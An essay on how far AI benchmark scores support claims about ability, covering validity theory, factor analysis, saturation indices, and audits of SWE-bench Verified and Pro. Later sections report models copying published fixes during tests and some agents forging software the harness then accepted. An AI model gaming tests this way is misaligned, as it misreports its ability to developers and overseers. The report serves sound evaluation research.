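Giving many models both the ARC-AGI-3 games and long office tasks would show whether a score on the games supports a claim about office work. Psychologists have checked human tests this way for decades, under the name of validity theory. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who set out the idea of construct validity in 1955, held that researchers validate an inference from a test, not the test itself. The same score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

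### Three claims from one GPQA score

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, work through an example with GPQA, the science test that experts wrote for research on supervising AI. They reproduce an announcement in which a developer presents GPQA as a measure of graduate-level reasoning, and they compare three claims that someone might make from a high score:

- The model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
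- The model can accurately answer graduate-level questions in specialised scientific fields.
- The model has a general ability to reason, which carries over beyond the fields in which people now specialise.

Researchers can directly check claims about answering questions by asking more questions, but they can only infer an abstract ability, or construct, such as reasoning. A claim needs more kinds of evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured.

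Content validity is the degree to which a test covers everything the claim is about. GPQA supports the claim about multiple-choice questions fairly well, because specialists wrote and checked the questions and most people from other fields failed them. But only about 20 of the 198 questions in the Diamond set are on biology, so a model could get all of them wrong and still score about 90%. The claim about specialised fields in general needs evidence from other sciences and from questions that aren't multiple-choice.

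Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts results outside the test. To show that GPQA scores predict success on the qualifying exams that PhD students take, researchers would have to give both tests to the same models and compare the results. The original GPQA paper did not make this comparison. A test that reliably predicts exam results is useful for that purpose even if the ability it measures, such as "mathematical reasoning," is badly defined.

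The claim that GPQA measures reasoning also depends on convergent validity, which means that its scores go together with scores on other tests of reasoning, and discriminant validity, which means that they don't go together with scores on tests of unrelated abilities. Models that do well on GPQA should also do well on logic puzzles, and their GPQA scores should follow their puzzle scores more closely than their scores on a test of memorised facts. Salaudeen and colleagues find that neither kind of validity has been established for GPQA. The non-experts who failed its questions even with a search engine provide some evidence that the test takes more than looking things up. But a model that has read much of the scientific literature may remember an answer that a person could not find in half an hour.

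Salaudeen and colleagues also consider whether decisions made from a score turn out as intended. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act counts a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and it lists benchmarks among the tools for judging this. Developers of such models have extra duties. If a benchmark measures the wrong ability, the developer of a dangerous model could avoid those duties, or the developer of a harmless one could be subject to them.

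### What it would take to call a score "reasoning"

Validity theorists disagree about what evidence would settle whether a score supports the claim made from it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts and applies them to language models.

Denny Borsboom's causal account, the strictest, holds that a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the test takers and differences in it cause the differences in their scores. To meet this standard for a language model, researchers would have to find its ability to reason inside the model and show that this ability produces the right answers. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, has so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or adding two numbers. A defender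 of the causal account could therefore conclude that nobody should speak of reasoning in models at all. Freiesleben thinks that goes too far, because such words help people describe and predict what models do.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane treat validity as a property of how a score is interpreted. Anyone who makes a claim from a score has to state the claim exactly, list what must be true for it to follow from the score, gather evidence for and against each of those conditions, and then narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka break the path from a score to a broad claim into stages. To support the claim "this model can reason", a GPQA score must hold first for new questions of the same kind, then for other tests of reasoning, and then for reasoning as people understand the word. A company that wants to act on the score must also show that the decision is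 useful and fair. Kane compares such stages to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of any one is enough to defeat the claim.

Freiesleben objects that this argument-based account stretches validity to cover everything from statistics to ethics and does little to clarify what reasoning is. Researchers could carefully defend every stage of the argument and still start from a poor idea of the ability they want to measure.

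He prefers the account of Cronbach and Meehl, in which a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations between abilities and test results. Before anyone calls a score "reasoning", he would have researchers take four steps:

1. Write down the network. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted map of human mental abilities. In it, reasoning covers tasks such as continuing sequences, drawing logical conclusions and planning. It should go together with working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, and should be independent of emotional intelligence.
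2. Build a benchmark for each task. One item might ask for the number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Two teams that build sequence tests separately should get similar results, and the scores should predict whatever practical outcome people want to use them for.
3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average, calculate it for many models, and check whether the averages relate to other abilities as the network says they should.
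4. If they don't, find out whether the benchmarks or the network are at fault, change one of them and start again.

By this standard, no GPQA score, however high, could show that a model reasons. A mismatch at the third step is plausible, since some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning tests and very low on working memory tests.

Freiesleben prefers the network because researchers can use it without first settling whether reasoning exists inside a model, and because they have to define reasoning before they build a test. He also finds it more practical with models than with people, since psychologists can rarely persuade the same volunteers to sit dozens of tests, while a model can take as many as researchers want. Borsboom objects that correlations are never enough, however strong. Freiesleben answers that a real cause would produce correlations, so a claim that the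 correlations don't support cannot meet Borsboom's standard either.

Freiesleben's choice to start from a human theory is harder to defend. He argues that people hear "reasoning" in its human sense, so the technical meaning should stay close to that. But Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that nobody can transfer the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities to language models without distorting it, and describes a study that tried. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac took the results of 591 models and grouped the benchmarks by the abilities in that theory, and the statistical model did not fit acceptably. Under Freiesleben's fourth step, the poor fit could come from either the benchmarks or the theory. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature, but his procedure does not determine which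 is at fault.

The accounts also disagree less than they seem to. Kane accepts that claims about abstract abilities usually need a network of this kind, and Freiesleben uses the argument-based account in his work with Zezulka. The network helps most when researchers disagree about what an ability is. Messick and Kane's questions are more relevant to a company deciding whether to use a model for a particular job.

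### What benchmark makers do in practice

Few benchmark makers come close to any of these standards. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues compare the usual practice to LinkedIn's puzzle games, which time players and tell them they are smarter than 95% of CEOs.

Their evidence is the review of 445 benchmarks mentioned earlier. The team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out most of those. Reviewers, 29 in all, read the remaining papers and answered a set of questions about each.

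Of the papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only about 41% of the papers therefore gave a definition that the reviewers considered uncontested. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5%, and researchers disagree about what it means.

Teams often chose tasks because they were easy to get. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied wholly on this kind of convenience sampling and another 27.0% relied on it partly. They explain the risk with AIME, the mathematics contest that developers highlighted most in 2025. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score may not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing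 a working database query for someone's question.

Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A paper without such estimates or tests can rank one model above another when the gap is due to chance.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Two reviewers each read a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The 16.0% is probably more reliable than the 47.8%, because it is easier to check whether a paper contains a statistical test than whether a definition is contested.

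The review also leaves out papers published after 2024 and benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference. It describes how academics build benchmarks, and the few tests that developers report most may be better or worse. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school word problems, generally valid for grade-school mathematics and doubt it only when people read its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

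### Does one general ability lie behind the scores?

Freiesleben's third step requires some abilities to be unrelated, but scores on almost all AI benchmarks are related. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median differed by only 0.11 between pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and pairs from different categories. If a mathematics benchmark agrees nearly as well with a coding benchmark as with another mathematics benchmark, the scores are weak evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

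Psychologists met this pattern in people first. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, lay behind it. Factor analysis is the method that grew out of this idea. It starts from a table of scores, with a row for each person or model and a column for each test, and looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why the columns move together. For each model it assumes that

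test score = (loading × factor) + error

The loading measures how strongly a test depends on the factor. The error covers everything specific to that test, such as an odd answer format.

Suppose three tests depend on one factor, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If all scores are on a common scale, the correlation between any two tests should be the product of their loadings, which gives 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 for the three pairs. The analyst works backwards, from the observed correlations to the loadings that fit them best. If some tests still correlate after accounting for the first factor, the analyst adds a second, and keeps adding factors until another would explain no more than it would in random data. The calculation does not name the factors, so calling one "intelligence" or "reasoning" is an interpretation that researchers have to defend.

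Principal component analysis is a related but simpler method. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, then the one that varies next most, and so on. It has no error term, so its components include the peculiarities of single tests.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the 39 benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's composite score. The first component accounts for about half of the variation, and the benchmarks that dominate it have positive weights of similar size, so a model scores high on it by being good at nearly everything. The second component is only borderline significant. A model's score on it rises with its results on tests of operating a computer and doing office tasks, and falls with its results on tests of video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five models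 that score highest on it are all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for progress on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat better evidence.

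If abilities rise together because of one underlying ability, a high average is a reason to expect good results on an untested task. If they rise together because developers pay to improve each one, the average is little evidence of how a model will perform on tasks that no developer has paid to improve.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines how the general factor changes over time. On five text benchmarks and 19 models, the first component explains 90% of the variation, compared with 40% to 60% in tests of people. On four benchmarks, it explains 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% for those released after September 2024, when developers began to sell models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer interprets this fall as a sign that models are specialising.

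But the 64% comes from only four models, and he treats his results as provisional. The figure may also be low because by late 2024 the best models were near the ceiling on most of these four tests. When scores are nearly the same, the differences between them may be mostly noise, which weakens correlations. The earlier 92% is probably too high as a measure of general ability, because part of it only reflects newer models being better at everything.

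Kearns suspects that much of the supposed general ability is size, measured by the number of parameters. He analyzed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tests from BIG-Bench Hard, which include logic puzzles, sarcasm and tracking objects as they change hands. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. Size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

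Kearns then let the hidden abilities depend on the model's size and replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because scores cannot fall far below guessing or rise above 100%. With these changes, the dominant factor split into three. The first accounts for 41% of the shared variation and covers simple counting and reading formulas. The second accounts for 36% and covers logic and a feel for language. The third accounts for 14% and covers tasks with many steps, which mostly only the largest models manage. He concludes that the single general factor was an illusion created by model size.

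His own results don't support that conclusion well. When he used the curve but left size out, the dominant factor split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split comes from the curve. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between the question sets only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size alone also predicted results poorly on a question set he had kept out of the analysis, with an average squared error of 3.56, against 1.16 for the abilities from his method and 1.47 for principal components. The difference between his method and principal components was not statistically significant.

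Even if the general factor is linked to model size, it could still be real. Larger models may do better on most tests because they are more capable. Kearns does show that the number of factors depends on the analyst's assumptions about how ability turns into scores, so a single large factor is weak evidence for a single ability.

### When the order of models is more reliable than the scores

Even if nobody can say what the general factor is, it ranks models, and claims about rank need less support than claims about ability. The best evidence comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, the photograph-labelling benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it.

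The programs did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs than on the old ones, but their ranking stayed much the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in how the two sets of photographs were put together. If the cause had been researchers' years of adjusting their programs to the old test, the newest programs should have lost the most, but they lost the least.

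On another version of their new test, with five guesses allowed per photograph, the eleven best programs lost only 0.5 to 0.8 points, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. The team's choice of photographs therefore affected the size of the drop but hardly changed the ranking.

Other studies that Freiesleben and Zezulka review found the same. Sixteen programs trained on ImageNet kept almost the same order on other image tasks, and six well-known methods brought similar gains when trained on a different collection of pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are good evidence of which program is better but poor evidence of how often a program will be wrong elsewhere. About 20% of ImageNet's photographs have more than one plausible label, and when experts accepted several labels per photograph, the gaps between programs shrank. The order is therefore less reliable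 for programs with similar scores.

The same limit applies to language models. Corrections to Humanity's Last Exam left their ranking mostly unchanged, but a different harness can reorder models only a few points apart.

A ranking of models is enough to choose between two of them or to judge whether a new training method is an improvement. But an employer can't tell from a ranking whether the best model is good enough to do the work.

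### From test scores to paid work

Some newer benchmarks are meant to answer that question by using tasks that people are paid to do. Two well-known ones are GDPval, from OpenAI, and the Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski discussed both on Epoch AI's podcast.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | self-contained tasks from a wide range of office work | real projects from Upwork, a site for freelancers |
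| What the model receives | instructions and the documents it needs, plus web search | the client's specification |
| What it hands in | a document, often just text | mostly images and other multimedia |
| Grading | people judge the work | people judge whether the client would probably accept it, using the freelancer's accepted work as a guide |
| Results at the time of the podcast | close to saturated | far from saturated |

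The Remote Labor Index is closer to a real job because a client wanted each piece of work and accepted a freelancer's version. Its graders also answer a question an employer would ask. At the time, they rarely had to make fine judgements. In one case, the model had to draw the Superman logo in a drawing program and produced an unrecognisable blob.

GDPval gives the model everything it needs for each task, whereas an office employee often has to find out what the client wants, which documents matter and whom to ask. This may explain part of the gap between the two results, but the kind of output probably explains much of it too. Models were far better at writing text than at drawing or editing video, so a low score on the Remote Labor Index is weak evidence that they would fail at remote writing work.

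Human grading is slow and expensive, but it allows tasks without a single right answer. APEX-Agents, a test of work in corporate law, consulting and investment banking, instead has a language model grade answers against a detailed checklist. One task is to decide whether a data breach broke European privacy law, and an answer loses a point if it overlooks a particular clause. Burnham finds AI grading believable on such precise points but is more doubtful about letting AI judge overall quality.

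Adamczewski had expected high GPQA scores to go with much larger economic effects, and he admits he was naive about what the test meant. He also sees a pattern in which researchers design a benchmark to stand for something broad, models do well on it, and the practical benefit is smaller than expected. His other example is GDPval, which its paper presented as an early indicator of automation, though he thinks its rising scores did not match productivity statistics. He suspects that long, messy tasks lose something essential whenever someone turns them into a test.

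Burnham replies that a test only supports claims about tasks like its own, and that people expected too much from benchmarks. He takes near-saturation of GDPval to mean that people can hand self-contained pieces of office work to AI, which fits his own experience with written reports that would take him less than a day. He thinks the name, a pun on gross domestic product, misled people into expecting automation. His colleague Florian Brand compares GDPval's tasks to fixing single bugs. AI became good at that, which changed how programmers spend their day but did not replace them.

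Burnham also thinks the benchmarks correctly indicated the general direction, since investors and customers began to spend heavily on AI as scores rose. He and Adamczewski disagree even about the Winograd schemas, puzzles about what "it" refers to. Burnham takes AI's success on them as a sign that computers had learned to handle language flexibly, which he considers one of the most important technologies of the decade. Adamczewski thinks little would have changed if progress had stopped there.

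The economy's slow response is weak evidence against GPQA in particular. Companies need years to reorganise their work around a new tool, so productivity could lag even if the scores were an accurate guide to what models can do. Adamczewski's stronger point, about Burnham's rule, is that nobody can say in advance which tasks count as similar to those in a test, and people nearly always want to know about tasks that differ a little from them.

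This is hard to judge for coding, for example. Burnham observes that coding agents are useful for many jobs that look unlike any public benchmark, but he thinks developers may have trained them on far more kinds of task than outsiders see. If so, whether a new task is "similar" depends on training data that only the developer knows, and an employer can find out whether a model can do a job only by trying it on the work itself.

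## How a benchmark stops telling models apart

Researchers can use a benchmark to compare models only while the models' scores differ. When the best models all score about the same, researchers usually look for a harder benchmark. But similar scores can have four causes, and mastery of the task is only one of them.

| Cause | Why the top scores are similar | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
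| The models have mastered the task | they get nearly every item right | see whether they also solve new items of the same kind | a harder benchmark |
| The test is too small | luck moves the scores by more than the models' real differences | calculate the margin of error | more items |
| The answers have leaked | weaker models remember or look up answers they could not work out | use unpublished items and block the internet | new items |
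| The remaining items are faulty | every model fails items that reject correct answers | ask experts to review the items that strong models fail | repair or remove those items |

A benchmark can have several of these problems at once. GSM8K had faulty items and leaked answers, although the leading models had also mastered it.

### An index of saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Mubashara Akhtar, Anka Reuel and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both cases the top models' scores are too close together to separate statistically, but in stagnation they are still well below the ceiling. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when a better kind of model appears, as Akhtar and colleagues say happened with ARC-AGI-1.

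They measure saturation with an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that luck could produce. Three calculations lead to it:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

index = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, written as proportions, and m is the "effective" size of the test. SE is the standard error, which measures how far apart two equally good models might score by chance. R is the gap between s₁ and s₅ divided by SE. The index is 1 if the two models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very high" at 0.9 or more, "high" from 0.7 to 0.9, "moderate" from 0.3 to 0.7, "low" from 0.01 to 0.3 and "very low" below that.

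Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of items, n, whereas an ordinary calculation of sampling error would use n itself. Some of their benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items, and using n would make the estimated noise on these so small that they would almost never count as saturated.

Suppose the best model scores 94% and the fifth best 90% on a test of 400 items, so m is 20. The standard error is √((0.94 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 20), or about 0.086. The gap of 0.04 is 0.47 standard errors, which gives an index of about 0.80, or "high". With all 400 items, the standard error is 0.019, so the gap is 2.09 standard errors and the index falls to about 0.01, or "low". The same scores can therefore count as high or low saturation, depending on m.

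A gap between two scores is usually considered unlikely to be luck if it is more than 1.96 standard errors. By the ordinary calculation, a test needs about 350 items to separate scores of 94% and 90%, and about 1,900 to separate 98% and 97%. The real numbers may be somewhat lower, because all the models answer the same items, and an item that is hard for one is often hard for the others.

### What a study of 60 benchmarks found

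Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. They selected text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had recent public scores, then added others to cover features such as multiple languages, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties of each, such as its age, size and who wrote the items.

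The index was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high for 14. One of these was MATH-500, which leading developers have stopped reporting. The five best models on it scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five problems, and its index was 0.92.

LiveBench, whose creators regularly replace its questions to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99, although its best models scored only about 79%. The formula doesn't include a ceiling, and Akhtar and colleagues estimate it as the best score so far, so the best model is always at the estimated ceiling. They accept that LiveBench has probably stagnated. The 29 benchmarks therefore include some on which models could still improve a lot, and the count doesn't measure how many tasks AI has mastered.

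The categories are also unstable. Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category when Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, and 23.3% did when they ignored test size. Comparing the best model with the third best instead of the fifth moved about half of the benchmarks to another category. The benchmarks' order from most to least saturated changed much less, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92.

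Neither version of the calculation is clearly right. Using √n instead of n greatly overstates the noise on large tests. The top five models on Humanity's Last Exam were 11.4 points apart, which is 1.23 standard errors with √n. That is low saturation on the index, but the models are indistinguishable by the study's own cut-off of 1.96. With all 2,500 items, the gap is nearly nine standard errors.

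The full number of items causes a different problem. The top score among five equally good models would typically be about 1.6 standard errors above the fifth by luck alone. That gives an index of about 0.07, or "low", even though the test cannot separate the models at all. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than the figure of 29 out of 60.

Akhtar and colleagues then looked for properties that predict saturation. When they considered all the properties together, age and test size had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks and smaller ones were more saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because a larger test lowers the index even when the scores stay the same. The effect of age looks modest on its own. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and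 the trend was not statistically significant.

The study found no clear benefit from several features that people expect to keep a benchmark useful. Tests with written answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI as one that had lasted. Models have since come close to a perfect score on its first version, so that finding reflects the models of 2025.

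They also conclude that private test sets, whose items or answers stay unpublished, do not prevent saturation. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had one, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. A private test set prevents leaks, and a model can still master a test that hasn't leaked. The finding is therefore weak evidence that private test sets fail to protect against contamination.

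### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench and its successors have had all four of the problems in the table. In the original, released in 2023, each task comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives the report and the code from before the project's programmers addressed it, and writes its own change. The harness then runs tests that the model cannot see. Some of these tests failed before the programmers' change and should now pass, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

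Many of these tasks were unfair, because the tests rejected correct changes or the report was too vague. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and published 500 good ones as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company then stopped using the test.

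OpenAI first looked at the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 of them, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task. In another 26, the tests checked for things that were not in the task description. For one of these tasks, programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, although the task described only one.

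The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, close to the 80.9% that the best model had reached. The real share of faulty tasks could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362. But it is probably well below the 59.4% found among the audited tasks, because faults are more likely in tasks that a strong model keeps failing.

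Models passed some tasks that should have been nearly impossible, which made OpenAI suspect contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, from the Django project, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

To find out how common such memorization was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out memorized details from a model. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

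The published examples are not equally convincing. GPT-5.2 wrote the correct fix for one task after a hint that the program should not query the database when the username is missing, but a good programmer could have worked that out from the hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, which it could hardly have guessed. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered. The test shows that answers had leaked into all three developers' training data, but it cannot show how many points the leak added to their scores.

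OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the test, though it still has results for 484 of the 500 tasks.

### SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes its tasks as resistant to contamination and closer to professional work. Many of the 731 public tasks, which come from 11 projects, require changes to several files. At first GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% of the tasks, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later the best score was 80.3%.

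In July 2026, five months after recommending this benchmark, OpenAI published an audit of it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents examined each task and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five engineers looked at each of the 286 tasks and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

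Some tests were too strict, and some instructions left out requirements or misled the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space while the hidden test expected two. Other tests checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass.

The model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks, because a model that failed all of them could not have scored much above 70%. One explanation is weak tests, which the engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

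Another explanation is that models looked up the answers while taking the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI agent to read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful ones, the model had copied the published fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the project's history, which came with the task. When Jain blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

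The model had copied the fix in about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points when it could no longer do so, which suggests that it could have solved most of those tasks itself. Some of the drop may also come from tasks where the model would have used the internet legitimately, as programmers do. Jain works for Cursor, which sells AI coding software and has its own private benchmark. But in his SWE-bench Pro results, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, dropped the most, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

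Copying also affected comparisons between models. In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its ranking of coding agents because some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 then moved ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

In October a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. It found that one leading model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved, and that only 237 of those solutions held up with GitHub blocked. The new harness lets the model connect only to the computer it runs on, and grades its work in a fresh copy of the project. The fresh copy matters because some agents had forged software they could not download, and the old harness would have accepted the forgeries.

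The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. This total of 480 is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the repairs changed only the files used for grading. Faults in the instructions or the tests affected 212 tasks, or 29%, though many of the repairs to these tasks only added a missing detail. For each repair to the instructions, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote a solution from the new instructions. The team kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

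Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the remaining 642 tasks (99.4%). That score may overstate the model's ability, even though people had checked the tasks and the model could not look up the fixes. The fixes were public before the developers trained these models, so the models may have memorized some.

The repair method may also have raised the scores. The team ran strong models on every task and looked for faults in the tasks they failed, so it was more likely to notice faults that lowered those models' scores than faults that raised them. Mastering these tasks shows only that a model can make a described change to an existing project, which is a small part of a software engineer's job.

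The repaired benchmark is saturated for the best models but not for others. The weakest of the 11 systems compared scored 87.2%, and several inexpensive models scored between that and the best models. The team also selected a "Hard" set of 51 tasks, on which scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%. The four leading systems scored between 88.2% and 98.0% on this set, but each task is worth about two points, and the team says that even this set cannot rank them.

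### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

OpenAI needed many engineers to check a single benchmark, and doing the same for hundreds would be too expensive. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.7. It read the instructions and the answer or tests for each of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and judged whether most of five experienced people, given only the instructions, could produce a solution that the benchmark would accept. The agent recorded a major fault if the instructions or tests made that almost impossible, and a minor one if people could succeed with some extra work.

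The agent found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Major faults were most common in benchmarks of safety (42.2%), medicine (41.5%) and professional work (38.4%), which often need complicated grading. They were least common in coding (14.1%) and mathematics (13.2%).

Wang and colleagues checked 56 of the major faults by hand. They fully agreed with the agent on 73% and at least partly agreed on 91%. If those rates held for all the benchmarks, the real share of tasks with major faults would be between 19% and 23%. But the sample came from only 12 well-known benchmarks, so the agent may have been more or less accurate on the rest.

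They also compared the agent's findings with faults that others had already found. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work in a computer's command line, the agent found 14 of 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed. Of the agent's findings, 58% fully matched a fault on that list, and the figures for two science benchmarks were 41% and 50%. Such lists are incomplete, so some of the unmatched findings may be real faults.

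The agent also missed many faulty tasks. It found major faults in only 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's engineers had found 82, and in 85 of the 731 in SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI had found at least 200. This may be partly because it did not see any model attempt the tasks. When Wang and colleagues also gave it records of such attempts in a separate test on eight benchmarks, the share of tasks in which it found major faults rose by an average of 8.5 percentage points. The total of 25.7% is therefore a rough estimate that may be too high for some benchmarks and too low for others.

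When Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed places in the rankings. These gains appear to come from removing tasks with minor faults as well as major ones. Tasks with minor faults are still solvable, so removing them may simply make the test easier. Removing only the tasks with major faults raised scores less.

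### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A benchmark score is a useful sign of a model's ability as long as the easiest way to raise the score is to make the model more able. Once developers compete for high scores, they may find easier ways to raise them.

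In Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the test with other programming languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 76.3%. After Jain blocked the sources of the published fixes, they scored 82.0% and 76.1%, so the newer model's lead shrank from 15 points to 6. The newer model had become better at both programming and finding answers, and the original score combined the two. OpenAI's models mostly lost less than the newest Claude models when the sources were blocked.

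Models can learn or find a benchmark's answers without anyone deliberately cheating. Developers train models on public code to make them better at programming, and that code includes the fixes that SWE-bench uses as answers. Training an agent to complete tasks may also teach it to look for existing solutions, which is often sensible at work.

Faulty tasks make the problem worse when scores are high. The best models had already solved most of the sound tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so much of the remaining room for improvement was in tasks whose tests rejected correct solutions. A model could pass those only by guessing or remembering what the tests required. A developer that kept trying to raise the score would increasingly have been rewarding guessing and recall instead of coding ability.

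Goodhart's law cannot explain everything in the table at the start of this section, though. A small test would fail to separate similar models even if no developer cared about the result, and people write faulty items even when no one is aiming for a high score. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks are more saturated because developers have spent longer working towards them, but they acknowledge that their data cannot show the cause. General progress in AI would produce the same pattern.

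Working towards a benchmark can also produce real improvements, as Recht and colleagues found with ImageNet. The law is therefore a reason to check whether gains on a popular benchmark carry over to new items, but it does not by itself show that the gains are false.

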